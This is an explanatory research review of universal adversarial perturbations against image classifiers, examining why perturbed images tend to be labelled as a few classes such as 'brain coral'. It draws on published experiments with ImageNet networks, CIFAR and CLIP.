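# Why adversarial images are misclassified into a few texture-like classes such as "brain coral"

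## Adversarial perturbations and the labels they produce

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong label, and usually too faint for a person to notice. Some kinds of attack produce the same wrong label for different images. For example, an attacker adds the same perturbation to photographs of a dog, a teapot, a church and a truck, and the classifier gives several of them the same label, which fits none of the photographs and which the attacker didn't choose. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, called these recurring labels "dominant labels".

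Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, use "brain coral" as their example of a dominant class that looks like the perturbation pattern itself. The name covers a number of stony corals whose surfaces have winding ridges and valleys like the folds of a brain. The valleys keep a nearly even width, so a close-up shows much the same pattern across the whole frame, with no identifying outline such as a head or a handle. Brain coral is therefore a texture-like class, meaning a class whose training photographs are largely filled by a repeating surface pattern. Chain mail and window screen are also texture-like classes.

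### Where the list of labels comes from

A classifier can label an image "brain coral" only if brain coral is on its list of classes. Most research on this subject uses the class list from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The version in common use dates from a 2012 competition and has 1,000 classes. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists brain coral as class 109, between sea anemone and flatworm.

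The organisers of the ImageNet challenge chose its classes partly at random, not as a considered inventory of the visible world. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the categories are nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers drew categories at random from those that ImageNet then covered and removed the obscure ones by hand. They later dropped some scenes, such as "New Zealand beach", because nobody could say where in the picture the object was, and in 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds. The resulting list has 120 kinds of dog, along with chain mail, chainlink fence, honeycomb and coral reef. No class is a subtype of another in WordNet, but a single photograph can easily show both a brain coral and a coral reef, and it still carries only one label.

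The organisers of ImageNet collected its photographs by searching for each class name on Flickr and search engines. Paid workers then checked the results. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the workers only confirmed whether the proposed object was in the picture, and had no alternative labels to choose from. A picture entered the collection if enough of them agreed. The resulting training set has about 1.28 million photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class. Each is labelled with one of the 1,000 class names, and there is no label for "none of these".

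### How a classifier arrives at a label

The input to a classifier is an array of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels amounts to 268,203 numbers. A neural network passes these through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. The last layer puts out 1,000 raw scores, one per class, and these scores are the logits. A final formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

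p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(1000))]

Here z(i) is the logit of class i. The formula preserves order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and its name is the label.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all 1,000 logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. In an invented example, a photograph of a panda produces a logit of 14 for "giant panda", 11 for "gibbon" and 10 for "brain coral", with all other logits far lower. The gap of 3 between panda and gibbon makes panda about twenty times as probable. If a perturbation subtracts 2 from the panda logit and adds 3 to the coral logit, coral leads panda by 13 to 12 and the label becomes "brain coral", even though most of the evidence for a panda remains.

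The network does the same arithmetic on any input. Given a grey square or television static, it still produces 1,000 logits, and one of them is still the highest. If all the classes were almost tied at a probability of 0.001, the label would be whichever class was slightly ahead. The highest probability can also be close to 1 for a meaningless picture, because the softmax only compares the classes with one another and has no option for "none of these". Psychologists call a test a forced choice when the subject has to pick from the options given, and a standard ImageNet classifier always works under this condition. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) discusses a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after minuscule changes to every pixel, and doubts that people could see a gibbon there even under a forced choice.

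If a classifier's list of labels has no entry for "noise" or "pattern", it has to assign images of noise and patterns to some other class. The label "brain coral" may therefore mean little more than that the other 999 labels fitted worse.

### What a perturbation may change

An attacker who could repaint the whole image could easily change its label, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. They usually cap the change to any single pixel value, measured by the L-infinity norm. With a budget of 16 out of 255, which Zhao and colleagues used, each of a pixel's three colour values can rise or fall by up to 16 steps, about 6 percent of the full range. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Some papers, such as *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022), rescale pixel values from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 16/255. For attacks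 that use one perturbation for all images, a budget of 10, or about 4 percent, is common.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran attacks that limited the perturbation's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for an average image. An L2 limit lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot, while an L-infinity limit lets them change every pixel, but only slightly.

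The two papers' budgets keep the perturbation faint to a human eye but don't restrict its pattern. A perturbation within a budget of 16 can be white noise (random pixel values drawn independently), diagonal stripes, or a mesh of winding grooves.

### Kinds of attack

Attackers do not find perturbations by trial and error, at least when they have the network in hand. They compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which a small nudge would most increase some quantity of interest. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, sort the methods into two groups. In one, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In the other, the attacker accepts a fixed budget and looks for as much success as that budget will buy. The simplest method with a fixed budget, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single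 step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L)

Here x is the image, ε the budget, and L the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so nearly every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. I-FGSM starts from the unchanged image, and PGD is the same except that it first adds a little random noise to the image.

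The type of attack can affect which wrong label the model produces. A smallest-change attack stops as soon as the image crosses into another class. An attack with a perturbation budget can keep changing the image well past that point and may end up in a different class.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label and maximises the loss on the correct class, which lowers that class's logit relative to the others. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong class and maximises its probability, its logit, or the gap between its logit and the highest other logit.

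The distinction decides what a pile-up of labels can tell anyone. If a targeted attack aimed at "brain coral" yields a thousand brain corals, the attack worked and there is nothing more to explain. If an untargeted attack yields them, the class came from somewhere else: from the network, from the training photographs, or from the way the method searches. (A targeted attack that misses can be informative too, since nobody asked for the label it lands on.)

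Attacks also differ in how many images a perturbation has to serve. For an image-specific perturbation the attacker optimises the change for one photograph, and has to start again for the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write the smallest-change version as

r(x) = the shortest r for which k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that causes errors when added to most images. The attacker now looks for one v, within the budget, that makes k(x + v) ≠ k(x) true for as large a share of images as possible. That share is the fooling rate.

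The procedure for finding v starts with a blank perturbation and goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current v doesn't already change a photograph's label, the procedure computes the smallest extra change that would push the photograph into another class and adds it to v. Whenever v exceeds the size budget, a projection step replaces it with the nearest allowed perturbation. The procedure repeats its passes through the set until the fooling rate reaches a preset level. It doesn't target any particular wrong label, so any labels that dominate emerge during the process.

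A universal perturbation adds the same v to every photograph, so whatever the wrong labels have in common must come mostly from v and the network. This makes universal perturbations the clearest case for studying why the labels fall into a few classes. The same concentration would be more surprising under image-specific attacks, because each photograph gets its own perturbation. Either those perturbations have something in common, or the class is easy to reach from almost any image.

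Finally, an attacker may not have access to the network at all. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the source model, and then tries it on another, the target model, whose internals are unknown. (The term is unrelated to the target label of a targeted attack.) The attacker relies on the two models having similar weaknesses. A commercial service may even keep its list of possible labels secret. Zhao and colleagues faced this with Google Cloud Vision, where they noticed a drift towards labels such as "art", "painting", "plant" and "grass".

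These properties combine freely. A perturbation can be universal and targeted, say, and the attacker can still try to transfer it.

### Three separate questions

The remark that adversarial images are classified as "brain coral" because the perturbation looks like brain coral combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One question is whether the wrong labels concentrate in a few classes, and how strongly. The dominance ratio measures this as the share of perturbed images that receive one of the k most frequent predicted labels. The fooling rate counts only how many labels changed, so a perturbation with a fooling rate of 90 percent might spread the changed labels over hundreds of classes or put them all in one. ImageNet's validation set supplies a baseline for the dominance ratio. It has 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, so a classifier that made no mistakes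 would give each label to 0.1 percent of them, and the ten most frequent labels would cover 1 percent.

Wrong labels could be concentrated in a few classes without those classes being texture-like. For example, most of them could be "teddy" or "golden retriever". Testing the texture claim requires lists of the actual labels, preferably from several networks and several perturbations, because a single striking example is easy to pick out afterwards. It also requires a criterion for calling a class texture-like that does not depend on already knowing which classes received the most wrong labels.

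Even if every dominant label were a coral or a fence, that would not show that attacks produce these labels because the classes resemble the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed instead that dominant labels occupy large regions in the space of all possible images, so a push in almost any direction is likely to end in one of them. If so, the perturbation's appearance need not matter. The resemblance could also be a by-product of the label. Once an attack begins to raise the logit for brain coral, for whatever reason, it will keep adding pixel changes that raise that logit further, and these may well look like coral to a human eye.

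"Resemble" can also mean either that a magnified perturbation looks like a photograph of a reef to a person, or that the network computes similar features from the two images. The label depends on the network's features, and two images can be similar in one sense but not the other. Finding a likeness after the label is known is weak evidence for either. A better test is to change the pattern while keeping the perturbation budget fixed and check whether the label changes with it, or to show the network the pattern with no photograph underneath.

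## How strongly the wrong labels concentrate

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues discovered the concentration almost as a by-product of looking for a single perturbation that would change the labels of most images. They computed one for each of six ImageNet classifiers, all convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Each perturbation was computed from 10,000 training photographs, about ten per class, and could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On the 50,000 validation photographs, which were not used in the computation, the perturbations changed from 77.8 percent of the labels for VGG-19 to 93.7 percent for VGG-F. The researchers then mapped where the changed labels went.

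### The label graph

The map is a directed graph, in which each point is a class and arrows join the points. An arrow runs from class i to class j if most validation images of class i get the label j once the perturbation is added. If 31 of the 50 tabby cat images get the label "quilt" and the other 19 get assorted other labels, the graph has an arrow from tabby to quilt and doesn't show the other 19. A class can have hundreds of incoming arrows but at most one outgoing arrow, because only one label can have a majority.

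Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew the graph for GoogLeNet, one of the six networks. It split into separate components, and within each component most of the arrows pointed to one label, which they called dominant. There would have been hardly any arrows if the perturbation had scattered every class over many labels, and many small clusters if it had moved each class to its closest look-alike, such as tabby to tiger cat or one terrier to another.

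The graph is good evidence that a few labels attract many classes, but it doesn't show how many images a dominant label received in total, because an arrow looks the same whether it stands for 26 images out of 50 or all 50. It also covers only one network and one perturbation. The same researchers computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the order of the photographs, and these differed a good deal. The normalised inner product of any two, which would be 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.1. The researchers didn't report whether all five led to the same dominant labels.

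The names of these classes appear only in the drawings of the graph. The paper's text does not discuss what kind of classes they are or claim that they resemble textures or the perturbation.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to explain this graph by guessing that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, but they did not measure the regions.

### Measuring the pile-up

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, put a number on what the graph leaves out. Sort the labels of all perturbed images by how often they occur, and write n(1) for the count of the most frequent label, n(2) for the next, and so on. With N images in total, the dominance ratio is

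D(k) = [n(1) + n(2) + … + n(k)] / N

Take 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and suppose that after the perturbation 520 of them come out as "brain coral", 110 as "chain mail", 70 as "window screen", 30 as "honeycomb" and 20 as "quilt", with the remaining 250 scattered thinly. Then D(1) is 52 percent, D(3) is 70 percent and D(5) is 75 percent. If all 1,000 labels were equally frequent, each would get a single image, and the three ratios would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 percent. Brain coral in this example has 520 times its equal share. (Chance alone would produce some unevenness. If the classifier drew its 1,000 answers at random, the luckiest label would typically get five or six of them, which is still only about half a percent.)

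The fooling rate limits D(1). An image can end up as "brain coral" only if the perturbation changed its label or if it already had that label, as about 0.1 percent of images normally do. So if a perturbation fools 40 percent of images, no single class can contain much more than 40 percent of all images.

### Nine networks and their favourite labels

Ye and colleagues computed universal perturbations without using labels. Just before the logits, a network represents each image as a list of numbers called its feature vector. They adjusted the perturbation to make the feature vectors of the clean and perturbed images point in directions as different as possible. This objective does not reward sending all images to the same class.

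They tried it, again with a budget of 10 out of 255, on six convolutional networks and three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. A vision transformer has no convolutional filters. It cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. Each perturbation was specific to the network under attack.

| Network | Fooling rate (%) | D(1) (%) | D(3) (%) | D(5) (%) | Most frequent label |
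|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.77 | 35.18 | 53.66 | 60.64 | pillow |
| GoogLeNet | 91.53 | 82.15 | 83.71 | 84.49 | brain coral |
| VGG16 | 98.45 | 93.32 | 95.43 | 95.95 | brain coral |
| VGG19 | 97.77 | 93.45 | 94.28 | 94.78 | brain coral |
| ResNet50 | 96.23 | 51.24 | 82.77 | 91.64 | bubble |
| ResNet152 | 95.59 | 86.42 | 91.51 | 93.16 | theater curtain |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.54 | 78.10 | 81.95 | 83.29 | spider web |
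| DeiT-S | 83.47 | 63.79 | 72.40 | 74.12 | strainer |
| DeiT-B | 85.58 | 79.32 | 80.44 | 81.09 | umbrella |

Ye and colleagues list the winning classes by number and name only number 109, brain coral. The other names come from the standard ImageNet numbering, which Hugging Face's dataset card uses. In all nine cases, the network also gave the winning label to the perturbation on its own.

Even the lowest concentration, AlexNet's 35 percent for "pillow", is about 350 times the share each label would have if the images were spread equally. AlexNet and VGG19 have the same fooling rate, 97.77 percent, but a single label accounts for 35 percent of the images with AlexNet and 93 percent with VGG19. With ResNet50, the top label accounts for half the images, and three labels together account for 83 percent.

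Images that kept their labels account for most of the apparent difference in concentration between the transformers and the convolutional networks, because the transformers have lower fooling rates than most of those networks. On DeiT-B, the perturbation changed 85.6 percent of labels, and the model classified 79.3 percent of all images as "umbrella". Roughly 93 percent of the changed labels therefore went to one class, a higher proportion than for GoogLeNet.

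Brain coral is the most common wrong label on three of the nine networks, and two of these, VGG16 and VGG19, differ mainly in their number of layers. So its reputation fits a certain family of older networks, but not networks in general. Spider webs and strainers have a repeating mesh, and theater curtains have folds, but pillows and umbrellas have plain outlines and are harder to call textures.

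Ye and colleagues also computed targeted universal perturbations on VGG16, each designed to push images into a chosen class. For ten classes picked at random, between 73 and 84 percent of images were classified as the target, compared with 93.7 percent for brain coral. The untargeted perturbation had sent 93.3 percent of images to brain coral, so targeting it made almost no difference. Brain coral was also an easier target for DF-UAP, an older attack method. The success rate was 91 percent for brain coral and between 24 and 82 percent for the ten random targets.

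The table gives one value per network and no spread over repeated runs, so it can't show whether a second perturbation for ResNet50 would again favour "bubble". The ratios also apply only when attacker and victim use the same network. Ye and colleagues tested each perturbation on the other eight networks too, but reported only fooling rates for those tests. The best of these transfer attacks on a DeiT model fooled 36.8 percent of images, so no single label could account for more than about 37 percent.

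### A replication with twenty classes

The concentration of wrong labels might depend on ImageNet's unusual list of classes. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Waris Radji, then an engineering student, repeated the original experiment on VOC2012, which has only 20 classes, such as person, cat, bus, sofa and potted plant. He took a version of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, that was already trained on ImageNet, gave it a new final layer for the 20 classes, and reached an accuracy of 75 percent. He then ran the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on 1,000 images, 50 per class. The fooling rate was 56 percent, below his target of 80 percent.

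Radji's label graph is more informative in that it weights each arrow by the number of images that moved along it. Some labels were again dominant. None of the 20 classes is a surface pattern in the way brain coral is, so dominant labels can arise without a texture-like class.

This is still fairly weak support. Radji didn't compute a dominance ratio, and with 20 classes an equal share is already 5 percent. The graph also grouped labels by category, with strong links between animals such as cat and dog, which looks more like ordinary confusion between similar things than a pull towards one class. Many VOC2012 photographs also contain several of the listed objects. If the label for a picture of someone walking a dog changes from "dog" to "person", the new label counts as an error even though the picture shows a person.

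### Original classes that keep their labels

The damage also varies by the images' original class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They computed a universal perturbation with a budget of 8 out of 255 and measured accuracy separately for each original class.

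The perturbation cut the network's accuracy from 94.9 to 20.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.5 to 6.6 percent on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell for every class except "bird". On CIFAR-100, many classes kept a high accuracy, while accuracy on the rest collapsed. Accuracy also varied between classes before the attack, but much less.

Birds kept their accuracy under one particular perturbation, but they are not hard to attack in general. In a second experiment, Benz and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 class, using only images of that class. These perturbations reduced the accuracy of every class, including birds, to around 10 percent or below.

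More likely, the spared class is the dominant label. If a perturbation pushes every image towards "bird", it pushes a photograph of a bird towards the label it already has, so the network still classifies it correctly. Benz and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they call the imbalance somewhat expected, given that universal perturbations contain the features of a certain class. But they didn't publish the distribution of wrong labels, so the link remains an inference.

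Their accuracy figures rule out the extreme case, in which every image receives the same label. If every CIFAR-10 image had been classified as "bird", accuracy would have been exactly 10 percent, since a tenth of the images are birds, but it was about 20 percent. On CIFAR-100, a single label for every image would have given 1 percent accuracy. The observed accuracy was 6.6 percent, with several classes still classified mostly correctly, which could reflect either a handful of dominant labels or one dominant label and some classes that the perturbation failed to affect.

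### CLIP and lists that can be swapped

Measurements on newer kinds of model are scarcer. The most useful come from *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which studied CLIP. CLIP's developers train an image network and a text network together on captioned images from the web, so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short sentence for each candidate class, such as "an image of a ship", and the model returns the class whose sentence has the vector closest to the image's. The user can therefore change the list of classes without retraining the model.

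Huang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on a pool of CLIP models, with a budget of 12 out of 255. They optimized it to move each perturbed image's vector away from the clean image's vector, much as Ye and colleagues did. They then added the perturbation to seven image collections and classified the results with an OpenAI CLIP model that was not in the pool, which made this a transfer attack.

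| Image collection | Classes | Most frequent label | Share of images (%) | Equal share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ray | 99.2 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ship | 87.6 | 10.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | snowflake / ice warning | 76.0 | 2.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | cheese factory | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | jay | 18.0 | 0.1 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 101 | cheese plate | 16.7 | 1.0 |
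| Stanford Cars | 196 | Bentley Arnage sedan 2009 | 9.8 | 0.5 |

The concentration varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-100 the model called nearly every image a ray, while on the car collection no label reached 10 percent. The ImageNet figure of 18 percent for "jay" is 180 times the equal share, but far below what Ye and colleagues found for any of their networks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ye and colleagues tailored each perturbation to the network it attacked and Huang and colleagues did not. The attack by Huang and colleagues was also less successful on ImageNet, where it removed about 56 to 63 percent of the accuracy, averaged over nine CLIP models, against nearly 98 percent on CIFAR-100. Images that keep their correct label don't add to any wrong label's share.

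The share of the top label can also understate the concentration. On Food101, the three most frequent labels were "cheese plate", "grilled cheese sandwich" and "cheesecake", which together accounted for 43.7 percent of the images. If the label list had only one entry for cheese, that label might well have been heavily dominant. Something similar could happen with any list that divides one kind of thing into many classes, as ImageNet does with dogs.

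What people saw in the perturbations was a poor guide to the labels, which is a problem for the idea that an attack produces whichever label its perturbation resembles. Huang and colleagues describe their perturbations as looking like buildings with nonsense lettering in between. SUN397 is a dataset of scenes that includes many buildings, but the model predicted a cheese factory, a trench and a discotheque. A cheese factory is a building, but so are many of the other classes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the ice warning sign may have been the predicted label because of some likeness to a cheese-like texture, but they did not test this.

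### Models with defences

Adversarial training can make a network harder to fool by teaching it to label perturbed images correctly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple form of this on VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network, added them to half of the training images at random, and trained it for five more passes through the data. A newly computed perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2 percent of validation images, down from 93.7 percent. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80 percent. They did not report whether the dominant labels changed.

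Later versions recompute the perturbations during training and work much better. Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained against PGD, the iterative image-specific attack. A universal perturbation lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 83.8 to 82.6 percent. With class-wise universal perturbations during training, accuracy fell from 93.6 to 93.0 percent.

Benz and colleagues measured accuracy, not how the wrong labels were spread, but their figures limit how concentrated those labels could have been. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so any one label can be correct for at most 10 percent of the images. The PGD-trained network mislabeled 17.4 percent of the perturbed images. Even if all of those errors had gone to one class, D(1) would have been 27.4 percent. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 89.1 percent for the undefended ResNet-18.

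Some original classes were still affected more than others in a ResNet-18 trained against a single universal perturbation, with "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog" affected most. "Bird" had been the only class unaffected in the undefended network, which is another reason to doubt that some classes are inherently safe.

Huang and colleagues tested two adversarially trained CLIP models, FARE and TeCoA. Their usual perturbations removed on average 13.4 percent of FARE's accuracy and 6.6 percent of TeCoA's. Perturbations with an L2 limit removed 58.3 and 27.0 percent, and adversarial patches, which alter a confined area of the picture without having to be faint, removed more than 95 percent on both. The patches could in principle drive most images to one label, but Huang and colleagues report only success rates for these two models, not how often each label appeared.

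Much of the recent work also reports fooling rates without measuring how strongly the wrong labels concentrate. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, compared many attack methods and found that adversarially trained convolutional networks resisted them better, but they measured untargeted attacks by fooling rate. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) includes attacks that start from a vision transformer and also reports fooling rates. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, computed perturbations without any photographs and fooled five convolutional networks on about 90 percent of images on average. They mention, citing earlier work, that dominant labels occur in this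 setting too, but they didn't measure how dominant the labels were in their own experiments.

The success rate of a targeted attack is the share of images classified as the attacker's chosen class. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) retrained seven convolutional networks so that a few strong features could no longer decide the label. Retraining reduced the average success rate from 79.4 to 2.8 percent and raised accuracy on the perturbed images from 12.6 to 69.3 percent. More than a quarter of the images still received a wrong label other than the target, and Sun and colleagues don't report which labels those were.

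## How one fixed perturbation outweighs the image

An invented classifier with only three classes shows how one faint pattern can override many different pictures.

| Input | Cat | Dog | Coral | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 9 | 6 | 1 | cat |
| Image B | 2 | 10 | 0 | dog |
| Change made by the perturbation | −2 | −3 | +9 | |
| A with the perturbation | 7 | 3 | 10 | coral |
| B with the perturbation | 0 | 7 | 9 | coral |
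| A with half the perturbation | 8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | cat |
| B with half the perturbation | 1 | 8.5 | 4.5 | dog |

The perturbation adds the same three numbers to the logits of both images. It changes the label of both the cat and the dog to coral because coral's gain plus the leading class's loss is larger than coral's initial deficit in either image. At half strength, coral's logit rises by 4.5, but neither label changes. Image A switches to coral at about 73 percent of full strength and image B at about 83 percent.

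A real network does not add logits like this. Its layers contain non-linear functions, many of which replace negative sums with zero, so a pattern of fine grooves might register strongly over a blank sky and hardly at all over fur. The same perturbation could add 9 to coral's logit on one photograph and 2 on another, and halving the perturbation need not halve its effect. The toy example also leaves the evidence for a cat intact, whereas in a real network the perturbation may prevent later layers from detecting the cat. I also made up the +9, and the example does not explain why a network would give it to coral rather than to teapots.

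### Comparing three sets of logits

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found a way to measure how much the photograph and the perturbation each contribute. They feed the photograph a into the network and record all 1,000 logits as a vector L(a). They then feed in the perturbation b without any photograph and record L(b). This is possible because a perturbation is an array of numbers of the same size as an image, although some of the numbers are negative and no camera could produce them. Finally they feed in the sum, c = a + b, and record L(c). The comparison uses the Pearson correlation coefficient:

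PCC(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / [σ(X) · σ(Y)]

The covariance, cov, is positive when classes with above-average logits in X tend to have above-average logits in Y. Dividing by the two standard deviations, σ, removes the scale, so the result lies between −1 and 1. If L(c) correlates more strongly with L(b) than with L(a), the perturbation contributed more to the output than the photograph did.

In the toy example, adding the full perturbation to image B gives logits that correlate at 0.61 with the perturbation's three numbers and at 0.12 with the image's own. Adding half the perturbation gives correlations of −0.11 with the perturbation's numbers and 0.78 with the image's.

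The correlation between logits indicates which input decides the label, at least when one of them does. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding pairs of ordinary photographs together, since the 990 or so logits below the top few might have been random. In one pair, the logits of the sum correlated at 0.88 with those of one photograph and at 0.19 with those of the other, and VGG19 labelled both the sum and the first photograph "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two photographs in 445, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96 percent of the time. In the other 555 pairs, the sum received some third label and the two correlations were closer together, averaging 0.63 and 0.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.27 in the 445.

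### Photographs as noise

Random noise contributes very little by this measure. When Zhang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the logits of the noisy photograph still correlated at 0.91 with those of the clean one. That standard deviation is about 25 steps out of 255, while their universal perturbations could change a pixel value by at most 10 steps.

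The universal perturbations nevertheless had far more influence. With one targeted at "sea lion", the correlation between the logits of the clean photograph and those of the sum fell close to zero, and the sum's logits correlated with the perturbation's instead. A plot of the photograph's logits against the sum's looked much like the earlier plot of the noise's logits against the sum's. An untargeted universal perturbation also correlated more strongly with the sum than the photograph did, though by a smaller margin.

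The researchers concluded from this that universal perturbations are features and that images behave like noise to them, meaning that an image's own logits barely help predict the logits of the image plus the perturbation. The perturbation sets the general pattern of the network's logits, and swapping one photograph for another changes that pattern only slightly and irregularly.

Image-specific perturbations gave the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted and untargeted ones with PGD, and in both cases the logits of the perturbed image correlated only weakly with those of the perturbation alone. The photograph remained the stronger influence, yet the label changed. Their explanation is that such a perturbation forms the features of the wrong class only in combination with the photograph it was made for, and acts like noise on its own. If that's right, features in the perturbation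 can explain dominant labels for universal attacks, but not necessarily for attacks computed for each image.

The comparisons in the main paper all use VGG19 and one randomly chosen photograph, with further cases in a supplement, so I wouldn't rely on them alone. If the noise interpretation is right and photographs are only background, the content of the photographs used to compute the perturbation should hardly matter. The researchers tested this by computing targeted perturbations from ImageNet and from three other collections, two of everyday objects and one of places. On GoogLeNet, the average success rate over eight target classes was between 58.9 and 60.0 percent for all four. The choice of photographs therefore made little difference, though plain white images and random noise worked less well as the background.

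### The label of the perturbation alone

The sea lion perturbation was targeted, but dominant labels come from untargeted attacks, which the same research group studied in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021).

They computed the perturbation v by minimising

L = CosSim(k(x), k(x + v))

where k(x) is the vector of logits for a photograph x. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length. Minimising it pushes the logits of the perturbed photograph away from those of the clean one, much as Ye and colleagues did with feature vectors. The method takes about a minute on one graphics processor, compared with several hours for the original algorithm.

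The perturbation changed 97.4 percent of VGG16's labels, and the network classified 90.1 percent of all validation images as "brain coral". Zhang and colleagues then ranked the classes by their logits for the perturbation alone, and again by their average logits across all the perturbed images. The two rankings were almost the same, and most of the classes with high logits for the perturbation were also among the most frequent wrong labels.

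The match between the rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging removes most of what the photographs contribute. ImageNet's validation set has equal numbers of every class, so the logits for cats, trucks and teapots largely cancel out. If logits added up, as in the toy example, the same perturbation at a tenth of its strength would still produce the same average ranking but change hardly any labels. The 90.1 percent figure is the evidence that the perturbation outweighs individual photographs.

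A layer-by-layer comparison supports this too. For 100 random photographs, the researchers measured the network's response at each layer to the photograph, to the perturbation and to their sum. The response to the sum was closer to the response to the photograph in the first few layers, but closer to the response to the perturbation in most later layers, especially the deepest ones. As optimisation of the perturbation continued, the responses to the sum and to the perturbation became more similar, and the fooling rate rose. The toy model is therefore wrong to treat the evidence for a cat as intact, because much of it has gone by the time the network computes its logits.

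Zhang and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for VGG16, and between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images kept their label under each. Any two of these groups shared more than 1,000 images, whereas unrelated groups of that size would share fewer than 40. The resistant photographs tended to contain repetitive patterns and strong contrasts. This was only a preliminary check, but it suggests that the photograph still affects the classification, and that it best resists the perturbation when it contains the same sort of patterns and contrasts as the perturbation does.

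### One network, several dominant labels

Attackers may not need photographs at all. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial "jigsaw" images and used them as the background for computing universal perturbations. These images are smooth within small areas, like natural pictures, and mix coarse and fine patterns.

| Images used to compute the perturbation | Average fooling rate over five networks (%) |
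|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 61.4 |
| Flat images | 62.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 67.9 |
| Jigsaw images, one fixed frequency | 79.4 |
| Jigsaw images, varying frequency | 84.1 |

The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses real training photographs, has an average fooling rate of 82.5 percent on the same five networks. The jigsaw images don't depict anything, so the effectiveness of these perturbations must come from the network and the optimisation. But fooling rates don't measure which labels the perturbed images received, and the choice of images has a large effect on those labels.

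In the supplement to the same paper, Zhang and colleagues computed universal perturbations from photographs of a single class, then tested them on images of all classes. Perturbations computed only from quilt photographs fooled VGG16 on 91.8 percent of images, compared with 97.4 percent for the full training set. The drop was larger on ResNet152, from 90.2 to 77.6 percent. But each of the eight classes they tried led to a different dominant label.

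| Class used to compute the perturbation | Dominant label |
|---|---|
| Carbonara | brain coral |
| Quilt | candle |
| Miniature pinscher | Irish wolfhound |
| Accordion | peacock |
| Tow truck | dome |
| Scoreboard | pillow |
| Sussex spaniel | timber wolf |
| Shield | German short-haired pointer |

Repeating the computation with the same class usually gave the same label, so this isn't random variation between runs. Brain coral appears once in eight, and candle and dome are not textures in any ordinary sense.

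I don't find the pairings easy to explain. The perturbation made from pictures of pinschers led to a wolfhound, and the one made from spaniels led to a wolf, even though the loss rewards logits unlike those of the original photographs, which I would expect to lead away from dogs. Similarity between classes doesn't explain all the pairings either, because shields led to a pointer.

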